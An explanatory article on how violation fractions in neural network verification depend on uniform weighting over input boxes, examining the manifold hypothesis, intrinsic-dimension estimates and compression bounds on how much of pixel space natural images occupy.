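# Data manifolds and the meaning of uniform violation volume in neural network verification

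## What is a violation fraction, and what is a data manifold?

Neural network verification is a branch of computer science in which researchers prove mathematical statements about how a trained network behaves on every input in a region. Ordinary testing checks the network only on a list of examples. Most verifiers return a yes or a no, but some return a violation fraction, which is the share of the region on which the network breaks a stated requirement. This number is hard to interpret for image classifiers because nearly all of the region consists of images that look like television static. People who raise this problem usually refer to a data manifold, a thin curved surface inside the space of all possible images, on or near which real photographs presumably lie.

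### Classifiers, properties and counterexamples

An image classifier is a function on lists of numbers. A grey image of 28 by 28 pixels is a list of 784 numbers between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072, since each pixel needs a value for red, green and blue. The classifier $f:\mathbb{R}^n\to\mathbb{R}^m$ takes the $n$ pixel values, computes a score for each of $m$ classes, and picks the class with the highest score. It does this for any list of $n$ numbers, including lists that are not photographs.

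A property of such a function has a precondition, which defines a set of inputs, and a postcondition, which specifies what the output must or must not be on those inputs. *Advancing Neural Network Verification through Hierarchical Safety Abstract Interpretation* (2025) gives the example of an autonomous vehicle or robot, where the precondition describes a situation close to an obstacle and the postcondition names the action that would cause a collision. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) describes local robustness as the most widely studied property for classifiers. Local robustness requires the network to give every input within a distance $\varepsilon$ of a correctly classified image the same class as that image.

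Verifiers normally search for a counterexample. If none exists, the property holds throughout the region. If one exists, the verifier returns it, but the user doesn't learn whether it is an isolated case or one of billions. Counting the counterexamples is a different problem. *Counting the Number of Solutions to Constraints* (Zhang, Ge and Ma, 2020) illustrates the difference with a logical formula in two variables that is true when both have the same truth value. The formula can be true, and two of the four possible assignments make it true. When the variables are real numbers, there may be infinitely many solutions, so volume replaces the count.

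*The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) shows why an engineer might want to count violating inputs. It uses the example of ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision avoidance system made up of 45 small networks with five inputs each. Under one property, the networks must not rate "clear of conflict" highest when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. 34 of the 45 networks violate this property, but a yes-or-no verifier cannot show which of them violate it on more inputs. For one of the 34, the paper's counting method put the share of inputs that violate the property between 2.35% and 5.22%, with at least 99% confidence.

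### The violation fraction and its two boxes

Let $X$ be the set of inputs that satisfy the precondition, and $V$ the part of $X$ on which the network breaks the property. The violation fraction is

$$\frac{|V|}{|X|}\ \text{ for finitely many inputs, or }\ \frac{\mathrm{vol}(V)}{\mathrm{vol}(X)}\ \text{ for continuous ones.}$$

Marzari and colleagues call this fraction the violation rate and compute it by repeatedly splitting $X$. A verifier first checks whether the region contains any violating point. If it does not, the region counts as safe. The verifier then checks for a point that obeys the property, and if there is none, the whole region counts as unsafe. If the region contains both kinds of point, the algorithm splits it in half and repeats the procedure on each half. Finally, it divides the total unsafe area by the original area. In their worked example, a toy network with two inputs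 should never produce a negative output on the unit square. On a grid with steps of 0.01, the square has 10,201 points, of which 8,951 violate the property, so the fraction is 87.7%. The exact method can't handle networks much larger than this. It hit a 24-hour time limit on a network with five inputs and two hidden layers of 32 nodes. Marzari and colleagues also prove that the problem is #P-complete, and nobody knows an efficient exact method for any #P-complete problem. Published fractions for larger networks are therefore usually estimates or bounds.

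The set $X$ is usually an input box, in which every coordinate lies in a given interval. The literature uses two very different boxes. The whole box $[0,1]^n$ contains every image that the pixel format allows. A small box around one image $x_0$ contains the images in which no pixel differs from $x_0$ by more than $\varepsilon$. The small box has volume at most $(2\varepsilon)^n$, which for 784 pixels and $\varepsilon=0.1$ is about $10^{-548}$ of the whole box. Even if a network failed everywhere in the small boxes around every picture ever taken, the violation fraction for the whole box would barely change.

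The boxes also suit different properties. In a small box, the points around the central image can be given that image's label. Static has no true class, so a property on the whole box needs a requirement that doesn't depend on one, such as that two networks agree.

Baluta, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And Its Security Applications*, measured such fractions with a tool named NPAQ. It handles binarized networks, whose weights are all +1 or −1, and they applied it to handwritten digits shrunk to 10 by 10 black-or-white pixels. For these images, the counterpart of a small box around a test image is the set of images that differ from it in a few pixels. One network misclassified on average 11.1% of the images within two pixel flips of a test image, and 22.3% of those exactly five flips away. The count that came closest to covering the whole box was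 for an attack, described below, in which four of the 100 pixels have fixed values and the other 96 are free, so it covers one in sixteen of the possible images.

### Where uniform weighting enters

Dividing by the total number of inputs gives each input the same weight. Baluta and colleagues acknowledge that reading NPAQ's count as a probability "implicitly assumes a uniform distribution" over the inputs. They mention weighted counting, which would let the user give some inputs more weight, but leave it for future work. Marzari and colleagues likewise interpret their 87.7% to mean that about eight of ten inputs sampled uniformly from the square will violate the property. They also list "estimating the probability of error" among the uses of the fraction. That use requires an assumption about which inputs the system will receive. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch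 and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) makes the assumption explicit by classifying #DNN-Verification as the special case of probabilistic verification in which the inputs follow a uniform distribution.

A uniform distribution over the input box is a crude assumption for ACAS Xu, but not an absurd one. The five inputs describe the positions and speeds of two aircraft, and most points in the box are encounters that could happen, though not equally often. The uniform distribution is a much stranger choice for images with 784 pixels.

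It is a choice, though, and other work makes it differently. Baluta, Chua and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks*, define the quantity for any distribution $D$ that the analyst can sample from:

$$p_D=\mathbf{E}_{x\sim D}[\psi(x)],$$

where $\psi(x)$ is 1 if the event of interest, such as a violation, occurs at $x$ and 0 if it does not. With $D$ uniform on the box this is the violation fraction again. Their tool, PROVERO, draws samples until it can decide, at a confidence the user sets, whether $p_D$ lies below a threshold. The freedom to choose $D$ went largely unused in their own robustness experiments, which sampled uniformly from a ball around each test image. (If distance means the largest change in any one pixel, the ball is a small box.)

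Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, assume Gaussian inputs instead, on the grounds that engineers usually model disturbances that way. The choice of distribution can change the failure rate. Suppose a network with a single input fails when that input lies between 0.9 and 1. The same network has a failure rate of 10% under uniform weighting on $[0,1]$, but about 3 in 100,000 under a Gaussian with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1.

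NPAQ's attack experiment shows a gap of this kind in trained image classifiers. In a trojan attack, someone trains a network to output a chosen class whenever a small trigger pattern appears in the image. Baluta and colleagues measured how often the attack worked on test digits carrying the trigger and on all $2^{96}$ images carrying it. For their largest network, with the digit 9 as the attacker's target, the attack worked on 58.39% of the test images after 10 rounds of training and on 74.83% after 30. Over all $2^{96}$ images, the share fell from 7.03% to 1.44%. NPAQ's counts are only accurate to within a factor of 1.8, at 80% confidence, but the fall is larger than that. An engineer who looked only at the uniform figure would have concluded that the attack was weakening, when it was working better on digits. Across 20 combinations of network and target class, the two measures agreed on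 which of three training snapshots was the most thoroughly trojaned in 10 cases, compared with about seven expected by chance.

### Manifolds and dimensions

A manifold is a set that looks flat from close up. The Earth's surface, for example, is curved and sits in three-dimensional space, but a person standing on it can describe any short walk with two numbers. The ambient dimension is the number of coordinates of the surrounding space, which is three in this example. The intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which one can move without leaving the set, which is two. The codimension is the difference between them, which is one.

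The manifold hypothesis applies this picture to data. In *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*, Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues (2024) state its simplest form, which is that high-dimensional data of interest often lie on an unknown manifold of lower dimension than the space around it. For images, the ambient dimension is the number of pixel values, and the intrinsic dimension is roughly the number of things that can vary in the scene, such as the angle of the light or the position of an object. The idea is attractive because a slightly deformed photograph is still a photograph, so the set is smooth in some sense, and because the set is sparse. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues imagine drawing images uniformly from $[0,1]^n$ until a human accepts one as natural, and conclude that for all practical purposes this would never happen.

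An input is on-manifold if it lies on the manifold and off-manifold otherwise. Off-manifold inputs include both a photo with a little noise added and an image of pure static. The hypothesis that data lie exactly on a manifold is probably too strict for photographs, because every camera adds some noise. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues note that it can be relaxed by letting the dimension vary from place to place, or by letting the data gather around a manifold without lying exactly on it.

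If data lie exactly on a manifold of lower dimension than the surrounding space, they have no probability density in the ordinary sense, because the manifold has zero volume in that space. Integrating over the surrounding space gives zero, so one has to integrate along the manifold instead. Boetius and colleagues assume that continuous inputs have a density, which excludes such data from their method. PROVERO needs only samples, so it could in principle work with such data.

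### A camera with two pixels

Suppose a camera has two pixels and photographs a lamp that can turn through a quarter circle. At angle $\theta$ the pixels record $x_1=0.5\cos\theta$ and $x_2=0.5\sin\theta$. Every picture the camera can take lies on an arc of radius 0.5 centered on the corner (0, 0) of the unit square. The ambient dimension is 2, the intrinsic dimension is 1 (the angle of the lamp) and the codimension is 1. The points (0.36, 0.36) and (0.9, 0.9) are both off-manifold, but the first is close to the arc and the second is far from it.

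The classifier's task is to report which pixel is brighter, with ties going to the first. This requirement makes sense everywhere in the square, so it can serve as the property. Let the classifier compute the score

$$s(x_1,x_2)=(x_1-x_2)(0.6-x_2)$$

and answer "first" when $s\ge 0$ and "second" otherwise. Below the line $x_2=0.6$ the second factor is positive and the answer is right. Above the line it is negative and the answer flips. The arc never rises above 0.5, so the classifier is right about every picture the camera can take. The strip above 0.6 makes up 40% of the square, and apart from a line of ties, which has no area, the classifier is wrong on all of it. The violation fraction is 40% and the error rate in use is zero.

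A classifier can also have a low violation fraction and get every picture wrong. This happens if a second classifier is wrong only within a distance of 0.005 of the arc. Those points form a tube around the arc with an area of $\frac{\pi}{4}(0.505^2-0.495^2)\approx 0.008$, so its violation fraction is 0.8%, and a buyer who compared the two fractions would choose it over the first classifier.

### The manifold objection

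The objection to uniform violation fractions generalises from this example to real images. As an argument about the whole box it has four premises.

1. Natural images lie on or near a data manifold whose intrinsic dimension is far below the ambient dimension.
2. That manifold, even with a margin of slightly altered images around it, fills a negligible share of the box.
3. A network's behaviour on the rest of the box is a poor guide to its behaviour on natural inputs.
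4. Inputs from the rest of the box do not reach the network in use, so failures on them do no harm.

Conclusion: the uniform violation fraction of an image classifier tells us next to nothing about how safe the classifier is.

A line of algebra shows what each premise contributes. Let $s$ be the share of the box that natural images and their margin fill, $v_{\text{nat}}$ the violation fraction inside that part and $v_{\text{rest}}$ the fraction outside it. Then

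$$\text{violation fraction}=s\,v_{\text{nat}}+(1-s)\,v_{\text{rest}}.$$

If $s$ is negligible, the number a verifier reports is almost exactly $v_{\text{rest}}$. This follows from the second premise alone. The number could still be useful, because $v_{\text{rest}}$ might correlate with the network's error rate on natural inputs or matter in its own right. The objection therefore needs both the third premise, which rules out the correlation, and the fourth, which rules out that $v_{\text{rest}}$ matters in its own right.

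The first premise supports the second but is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. A set can have full dimension and still fill almost none of a box, so the second premise could be true even if the manifold hypothesis were false. The second premise could also fail if the hypothesis were true, because the margin around a manifold has volume even though the manifold itself has none. How much volume the margin adds depends on its width and on the codimension.

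Early evidence on the third premise is mixed. The trojan counts support it, though they come from small binarized networks on 100-pixel digits. PROVERO's results count against it, at least close to an image. For each test image, Baluta and colleagues recorded how large a ball had to become before more than about one uniform sample in a thousand was misclassified. They compared this with the smallest change at which a standard attack, which follows the network's gradient towards an error, first succeeded. Over 38 networks, the average correlation was 0.86. So uniform sampling can provide information about inputs that it would almost never draw. But an attacker's perturbed image is not a photograph either, and all of these balls were centred on real images, so a uniform sample from a small ball is still a recognisable picture with added noise.

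## Do natural images lie on a low-dimensional manifold?

The first premise of the manifold objection has a strict and a loose version. In the strict version, every natural image lies exactly on the manifold. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux (2025), in *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, write this as $P(X\in M)=1$, where $X$ is a random image from the data source and $M$ is a manifold of lower dimension than the pixel space. In the loose version, most of the probability lies close to $M$. *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis* (2013) uses the loose version and examines how many samples are needed to test it. The test needs limits, set in advance, on how far the data may lie from $M$, on the dimension and volume of $M$, and on how tightly $M$ may bend. Without these limits, the loose version would fit any finite collection of images, because a one-dimensional curve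 that bends enough can pass through all of them.

Neither version holds for every kind of data. *Dimension-independent rates for structured neural density estimation* (2024) points out that data whose coordinates vary independently, as the pixels of static do, cannot satisfy the hypothesis. In a photograph, by contrast, neighbouring pixels usually resemble each other. The same paper cites a 2008 finding by Carlsson and colleagues that 3 by 3 pixel patches from natural images, each described by nine numbers, concentrate around a two-dimensional surface. That finding covers only small patches, and the evidence for whole images consists mostly of dimension estimates.

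### From distances to a dimension

Doubling the radius multiplies the area of a disc by 4, the volume of a ball by 8, and the volume of a $d$-dimensional ball by $2^d$. Suppose the data points near an image are spread evenly over a small, nearly flat piece of a $d$-dimensional manifold. The number of points within distance $r$ of that image then grows in proportion to $r^d$, however many pixels the images have. If 10 neighbours lie within distance 1 and 80 lie within distance 2, then $d$ is 3.

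Levina and Bickel turned this into a maximum-likelihood formula in 2004. The derivation is short, and Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, give it in these steps. Let $T_j$ be the distance from an image $x$ to its $j$-th nearest neighbour, and consider the ball around $x$ that just reaches the $k$-th neighbour. The $k-1$ nearer neighbours are scattered evenly inside this ball, so each of them lies within a fraction $u$ of the radius with probability $u^d$, which corresponds to a density of $d\,u^{d-1}$. Writing $u_j=T_j/T_k$, the log-likelihood of the observed fractions is, up to a constant,

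$$(k-1)\log d+(d-1)\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}\log u_j .$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $d$ to zero gives the estimate

$$\hat d=\frac{k-1}{\log(T_k/T_1)+\log(T_k/T_2)+\dots+\log(T_k/T_{k-1})},$$

which is one divided by the mean of the logarithms.

If $k=4$ and an image's four nearest neighbours lie at distances 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, the logarithms of the largest distance divided by each of the other three are 0.693, 0.357 and 0.105. Their mean is 0.385, so the estimated dimension is $1/0.385\approx 2.6$. For a second image with distances 0.90, 0.95, 0.98 and 1.00, the mean logarithm is 0.059 and the estimate is about 17. Neighbours at nearly equal distances indicate a high dimension because most of the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies near its surface.

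To get a single estimate for a dataset, researchers usually average the inverses of the local estimates and invert the result, as MacKay and Ghahramani proposed. This gives low local estimates more influence than a plain average would. For the two images above, the result is 4.5, compared with a plain average of 9.8.

The two-nearest-neighbour method, TwoNN, uses only the ratio $T_2/T_1$ at each point. Under the same assumptions, this ratio exceeds a value $\rho \geq 1$ with probability $\rho^{-d}$. For example, the second neighbour is more than 10% farther away than the first for about 39% of the points in a 10-dimensional dataset and about 15% in a 20-dimensional one. The method finds $d$ by plotting $-\log$ of the share of points whose ratio exceeds $\rho$ against $\log\rho$. The plotted points should fall on a straight line through the origin with slope $d$. The manifold's curvature has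 little effect on the estimate because two neighbours span a very small region, but noise has a large effect because it distorts the shortest distances most.

### Photographs, and images of known dimension

In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) applied the maximum-likelihood formula to seven image datasets with $k$ set to 3, 5, 10 and 20. The estimates ran from 7 to 13 for MNIST (handwritten digits, 784 pixels each), from 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs, 3,072 pixel values each) and from 26 to 43 for ImageNet (photographs, 150,528 pixel values each). The lowest estimate for each of these datasets came from $k=3$. The choice of $k$ can roughly double the estimate, but every estimate is a tiny fraction of the ambient dimension.

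Nobody knows the true dimension of ImageNet, so Pope and colleagues tested the method on images from BigGAN, a generative model that turns 128 latent numbers into a picture. If all but ten of those numbers are fixed at zero, the pictures form a set of dimension at most ten, because no operation in the network can raise the dimension. For pictures of basenjis, a breed of dog, the estimates settled around 10. For some other subjects, the estimates were below 10 for every choice of $k$, possibly because the generated pictures did not vary in all ten ways.

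The check is less reassuring at higher dimensions. These are the estimates for 10,000 basenji pictures as the number of free latent numbers rises:

| Free latent numbers | Estimate, $k=3$ | Estimate, $k=20$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 2.6 | 5.5 |
| 8 | 6.1 | 11.8 |
| 16 | 10.5 | 19.0 |
| 32 | 16.0 | 27.9 |
| 64 | 20.0 | 31.9 |
| 128 | 20.0 | 31.3 |

The estimate doesn't change between 64 and 128 free latent numbers. Some of this flattening may be real, since the number of free latent numbers is only an upper limit on the dimension. In *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data*, Brown, Caterini and colleagues (2022) found the same pattern with 64,000 generated images of golden retrievers. The dimension could have been as high as 120, but the estimate was 22. ImageNet has far more images than either test, so its estimates presumably level off at a higher dimension.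 Still, a method that may return about 30 for any dimension above 60 is weak evidence that ImageNet has dimension 43 rather than, say, 200.

In another experiment, Pope and colleagues added uniform noise to CIFAR-10 along a known number of independent directions, which guarantees that the dataset has at least that many dimensions. With 256 noise directions, the estimate rose only from 13 to 19.7 for $k=3$ and from 21 to 27.6 for $k=5$. With 2,560 directions, the two estimates were 136 and 197. Pope and colleagues had expected the estimates to be too low, because the dataset has too few images for such dimensions and because differences in image content can affect the distances between images more than the noise does. But since adding 256 dimensions raised each estimate by only about seven, an estimate in the twenties for the clean dataset doesn't rule out a couple of hundred more directions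 in which photographs vary slightly. It seems safer to read these numbers as a rough count of the directions in which images differ a lot.

### Why estimators disagree, and why they come out low

Different methods give different estimates of dimension for the same images. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux compared eight estimators on 6,742 MNIST images of the digit 1, which is little more than a stroke with a position, slant and thickness. The estimates ranged from 7.9 to 84.7. For 698 pictures of a sculpted face, in which only three parameters vary (two camera coordinates and the direction of the light), they ranged from 3.5 to 25.7.

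The spread is a little less alarming than it looks, because one estimator, CA-PCA, produced the highest figure in both cases. CA-PCA counts the directions in which a neighbourhood has noticeable variance and corrects the count for curvature. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux suggest that in images, many small variances add up and distort this count. Yet CA-PCA was among the best performers on artificial shapes of known dimension, so doing well on such shapes doesn't guarantee accuracy on images. Six of the other seven figures for the digit lie between 7.9 and 13, but this agreement depends partly on earlier work. One of the six comes from earlier studies that used an adapted version of the estimator DANCo. When Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux ran the original version on their real datasets, it often returned values close to the ambient dimension, and they cited the older figures instead. The range of 8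 to 11 that they treat as plausible for the digit also comes from earlier estimates.

Das, Iosue and Albert (2025), in *HomID*, take the disagreement to mean that either the manifold hypothesis is wrong or the estimators are biased. Their experiments support the second explanation but don't rule out the first. They ran six estimators on five constructed manifolds whose dimension is known from the construction but whose local shape differs from one direction to another. On four of the five, all six estimators did worse than on the usual test shapes. Since these are manifolds of known dimension, the errors must come from the estimators.

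The best documented bias in dimension estimates is downward. Schulte and Rügamer drew 5,000 points uniformly from balls of known dimension and applied both the maximum-likelihood formula and TwoNN. Both gave estimates that were too low, and the shortfall grew steeply with the true dimension. Changing the ambient dimension made little difference, so the bias does not come from the number of pixels.

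It comes from having too few points for the dimension. If $n$ points fill a $d$-dimensional ball of radius 1 evenly, the nearest one to the centre lies at a distance of about $n^{-1/d}$. With 50,000 points, roughly the number of training images in CIFAR-10, that distance is 0.34 in ten dimensions and 0.90 in a hundred. In a hundred dimensions, a point's neighbourhood is therefore almost as wide as the whole dataset. For most points, a ball that wide reaches past the edge of the data, so neighbours accumulate more slowly than $r^d$ and the estimate drops. Bringing the nearest neighbour within a tenth of the radius would take about $10^d$ points, which is more than any image collection contains once $d$ is in the dozens.

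One response is to treat the estimates as lower bounds and compare only their relative sizes. Schulte and Rügamer show that even this can fail, at least inside neural networks. Nearly every layer of a network is a Lipschitz map, which stretches the distance between two inputs by no more than a fixed factor and so cannot raise the dimension of a dataset. Yet the estimated dimension of the same images usually rises over the first layers. Since the true dimension cannot rise, the bias in the estimates must change from layer to layer.

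This proof concerns the internal representations of networks and does not show whether estimates for raw pixels at least rank datasets correctly. Some evidence suggests that they do at low dimensions. When Pope and colleagues took a set of printed characters and added scaling, shifting, rotation and shearing one at a time, the estimate rose with each addition. The proof also has a consequence for raw images. If the estimates are accepted as lower bounds, the dimension of the pixel images must be at least as high as the largest estimate at any later layer, because no layer can add dimensions. An estimate made from the pixels alone would then be too low by at least the difference between it and that largest estimate. Schulte and Rügamer found a candidate for what the estimates measure instead of dimension. The estimates closely track how evenly the variance is spread across linear directions,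 which fits the result of the noise experiment on CIFAR-10.

Diffusion models can be used to estimate intrinsic dimension without counting neighbours. A diffusion model generates images by removing noise step by step. To do this, it learns the score, which is the direction of change that most rapidly makes a slightly noisy image more probable. Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues (2022), in *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold*, prove that if the data concentrate around a manifold, the score points towards it as the noise becomes small. Scores computed at many slightly noisy copies of one image therefore span the directions that lead off the manifold. Subtracting the number of independent directions, called the codimension, from the number of pixel values gives the intrinsic dimension at that image. This method outperformed established estimators in controlled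 tests, including some on images.

But the model has to learn the score from a finite dataset, so the shortage of data is still a problem. *Losing dimensions* (2024) trained a diffusion model on points from a flat manifold of known dimension. With enough data, the dimension estimated from the model's score was correct. With less data, the estimate was correct at first but fell below the true value as the noise became smaller, because the model lost some of the manifold's directions. The paper describes the same behaviour in models trained on real images.

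### Noise and the strict version

Camera noise is a problem in principle for the strict claim that natural images lie exactly on a low-dimensional manifold. Suppose the noise-free images of all possible scenes did form such a manifold $M$. A camera adds a continuous error to each pixel, and the errors at different pixels are largely independent, so they can shift the image in any direction in pixel space. The probability $P(X\in M)$ that a recorded image $X$ lies exactly on the manifold therefore drops from 1 to 0, however small the errors are.

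Theoretical work handles this in different ways. *On the Need for Topology-Aware Generative Models for Manifold-Based Defenses* (2019) adds a little noise around every point on a union of manifolds, which gives a probability density on all of $\mathbb{R}^n$. *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier* (2018) mixes data from a manifold with full-dimensional noise, so the mixture's intrinsic dimension equals the ambient one. It still proves that how fast its method learns depends only on the dimension of the underlying manifold. For learning, then, it can be enough that the data lie near a low-dimensional set. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues similarly defend the strict assumption as a useful first step, even for someone who believes it is slightly off.

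The two-pixel camera from the previous section shows how the strict and loose versions differ. Its noiseless pictures lie on an arc in the unit square. If each pixel has an independent Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 0.005, practically no picture lies on the arc, so the strict version fails. The loose version still holds, because about 95% of the pictures lie within 0.01 of the arc, in a band that takes up 1.6% of the square.

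Noise also makes the intrinsic dimension depend on the scale of measurement. At distances much smaller than 0.005, the pictures from this camera fill a two-dimensional region, and at larger distances they follow a one-dimensional curve. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux saw this effect when they added Gaussian noise to points on a five-dimensional sphere in ten-dimensional space. All eight estimates rose with the noise, and those from TwoNN and DANCo rose the most. In their wider tests, a larger sample did not fix the problem. Small neighbourhoods contain mostly noise, while large ones include too much of the manifold's curvature, and there may be no neighbourhood size that avoids both. Some statisticians have therefore stopped trying to estimate the true dimension and instead look for an "effective dimension", one that describes the data well enough at a chosen scale.

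Digital storage raises a separate difficulty. A stored pixel usually takes one of 256 values, so the set of possible files is finite and therefore has dimension zero. This makes the strict version literally true of both photographs and static, and so useless. Schulte and Rügamer argue for ignoring the rounding, because it comes from the recording and the light that a camera records varies continuously. That is reasonable, but ignoring the rounding doesn't remove the noise, which enters before it.

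The loose version has better support. The most persuasive evidence comes from comparing clean and noisy CIFAR-10 photographs. With $k=3$ or $k=5$, the formula gives a dimension of 13 or 21 for the clean photographs, and 136 or 197 for the same photographs with noise added in 2,560 directions. Both datasets have the same number of images and pixels, so a shortage of samples alone cannot explain the gap. Clean photographs vary strongly in far fewer directions than noisy ones. This supports a thin set with some thickness around it, but leaves the exact dimension open. This evidence is nearly enough for the objection, whose first premise requires only a dimension far below the ambient one, and even 85 is far below 784.

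The argument should still account for the thickness, however. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 per value changes no single value much, but it moves a 3,072-value image a total distance of about $0.01\sqrt{3072}\approx 0.55$. Two images of random static are about 22.6 apart. "Near the manifold" therefore includes distances that are small compared with the box but well above zero. The second premise concerns how much of the box lies within those distances.

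### One manifold or many

A single manifold has the same dimension everywhere. Brown and colleagues find this implausible for images, since it should take more numbers to describe a handwritten 8 than a handwritten 1. There is also no obvious path from a 2 to an 8 that passes only through digits, because the images in between would be neither a 2 nor an 8. Brown and colleagues instead propose the union-of-manifolds hypothesis, in which the data lie on several separate manifolds whose dimensions may differ.

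To test whether the pieces are separate, Brown and colleagues used a limitation of generative models. They prove that a model that sends a connected latent space through a continuous network can only produce a connected set of images. If the real images form disconnected pieces, such a model must also produce some images in the gaps between them. They compared one model for a whole dataset with a group of models, one per class, using the same amount of computation. They scored the results with FID, which measures the difference between generated and real images, so lower is better. On MNIST the separate models scored 13.5 and the single model 19.1. Splitting the data into random groups gave 23.7, so the advantage did not come from having more models. The order was the same for clothing images. For photographs of house numbers, the random split scored slightly better, but the results were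 too noisy to be conclusive. On CIFAR-100 the single model scored best, which they attribute to the small number of images per class.

They then applied the maximum-likelihood formula to each class separately. In five of the six datasets, all except the house numbers, the estimates varied widely between classes for every choice of $k$. On CIFAR-100, classes with higher estimates were somewhat harder to classify, with correlations between the estimate and test accuracy of around −0.25. The estimator's biases apply here too, so a class could get a higher estimate because its variance is spread more evenly. Brown and colleagues also say that classes match the pieces only roughly, since 1s and 7s might share a piece, and that the dimension could change within a piece, which their hypothesis does not cover. A photograph of a clear sky and one of a crowded street may well differ in local dimension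 even if they have the same label.

The manifold objection changes little if images lie on several manifolds rather than one, because a finite union of thin sets is still thin. The dimension to use is then that of the highest-dimensional piece, but the standard estimate for a pooled dataset leans towards the lowest. For example, Brown and colleagues mixed two equally large groups of generated dog images with separate estimates of 22 and 3. The estimate for the mixture was 5, close to what averaging the inverses predicts. The 22 is the relevant figure for how much room the images take up, and a figure such as 43 for all of ImageNet may hide classes with considerably more dimensions.

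## How much of the whole box is natural?

The second premise of the manifold objection is that natural images, with a margin of slightly altered images around them, fill a negligible share of the whole box. Dimension estimates can't settle this, because they are unreliable and the margin has volume whatever the dimension is. Data compression is a better starting point, since the number of bits needed to encode a photograph limits how many photographs there can be.

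### Counting images by code length

A density model assigns a probability $p(x)$ to every image $x$ that the pixel format allows. The code length of $x$ is $-\log_2 p(x)$ bits. A compressor built on the model can store $x$ in a file of roughly that size, so more probable images get shorter files.

Every image with a code length of $b$ bits or less has a probability of at least $2^{-b}$. Since all the probabilities add up to 1, there can be at most $2^b$ such images. For example, no model can give more than eight images a code length of three bits or less.

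A 32 by 32 colour image has 3,072 values with 256 levels each, so the format allows $256^{3072}=2^{24576}$ images. If natural images need at most $c$ bits per value, their share of the format is

$$s\le\frac{2^{3072c}}{2^{3072\cdot 8}}=2^{-3072(8-c)}.$$

Each stored image corresponds to one cell of the continuous box, and all cells are the same size, so this share of images is also a share of the box's volume. At 2.5 bits per value, it is at most $2^{-16896}$, or about $10^{-5086}$.

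Published figures are now slightly lower than that. Li, Basri and Kluger (2025), in *Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical Volume-preserving Maps*, trained a diffusion model that works from a coarse version of the image to a fine one. It averaged 2.35 bits per value on CIFAR-10 test images, which lowers the share to about $10^{-5225}$. Shen, Gan and Ling (2025), in *Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start*, reached 2.49 and listed 2.35 as the best rival result. Both groups also compressed the images, Li, Basri and Kluger to 2.37 bits per value and Shen and colleagues to 2.57, so the theoretical figures are close to what a compressor achieves.

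The bound holds even for a poor model, because it uses only the fact that probabilities add up to 1. A poor model gives natural images longer codes, which makes the bound weaker. *Entropy Is Invariant, Codelength Is Not* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) splits the expected code length of what remains of an image, after a coarse version has been sent, into its entropy and two excess terms. The entropy is the lowest average that any code can reach. One excess term comes from predicting groups of values as if they were independent of each other, and the other comes from an imperfect fit. Neither can be negative, so better models can only bring the average down towards the entropy.

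Even the PNG format gives a usable bound. Different images need different files, and there are fewer than $2^{b+1}$ files of at most $b$ bits. In tests by Li, Zheng and colleagues, PNG files of full-size photographs averaged between 3.9 and 4.5 bits per value, depending on the collection. Among all possible images with a million pixels, the share that fit in 4.5 bits per value is at most about $10^{-3{,}160{,}000}$.

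An average is a weak cutoff, though, because many photographs have longer codes and would not be counted. For a CIFAR-10 diffusion model in *StAD* (2026), the code lengths of 2,048 test images had a mean of 3.40 bits per value and a standard deviation of 0.58. By the one-sided form of Chebyshev's inequality, at most one image in ten can lie three or more standard deviations above the mean, whatever the shape of the distribution, so a cutoff of 5.2 bits per value includes at least nine in ten of these images. Even with this weaker model and a generous cutoff, the share is at most about $10^{-2589}$.

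The count also includes many images that nobody would call natural. Li, Basri and Kluger list how well several models distinguish CIFAR-10 photographs from other inputs, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Glow, an older model, scored 1.0 against static but 0.0 against images of a single flat colour, which means it rated the flat images as more typical than the photographs. Including such images is harmless here because it only makes the bound larger than the true share.

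The measured code lengths already include camera noise, because a lossless code has to record the noise along with the scene. The noise that rules out the strict version of the manifold hypothesis is therefore not a problem here either.

### Resolution and margin

Dube (2018) argued earlier, in *High Dimensional Spaces, Deep Learning and Adversarial Examples*, that the natural share of the box shrinks as resolution grows. Doubling the width and height of a grey image turns each pixel into four, which adds three new values with $256^3$ possible combinations. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph resemble each other, so only some number $t$ of these combinations keep the image natural. If the original image had $n$ pixels, the natural share is multiplied by $(t/256^3)^n$. Even if half of all combinations kept the image natural, doubling the width and height of a 32 by 32 image would multiply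 the share by $2^{-1024}$, or about $10^{-308}$.

Dube assumed that $t$ is smaller than $256^3$ and did not measure it. Code lengths supply the measurement. These are the averages that Li, Basri and Kluger report for their best model, with the shares they imply:

| Images | Values per image | Bits per value | Share of the box, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 32 by 32 | 3,072 | 2.35 | $10^{-5225}$ |
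| ImageNet, 32 by 32 | 3,072 | 3.32 | $10^{-4328}$ |
| ImageNet, 64 by 64 | 12,288 | 2.95 | $10^{-18680}$ |
| ImageNet, 128 by 128 | 49,152 | 2.64 | $10^{-79308}$ |

Larger images need fewer bits per value, presumably because neighbouring pixels are more alike. ImageNet covers many more subjects than CIFAR-10, which raises the bits per value at the same resolution, but this effect is small compared with that of resolution.

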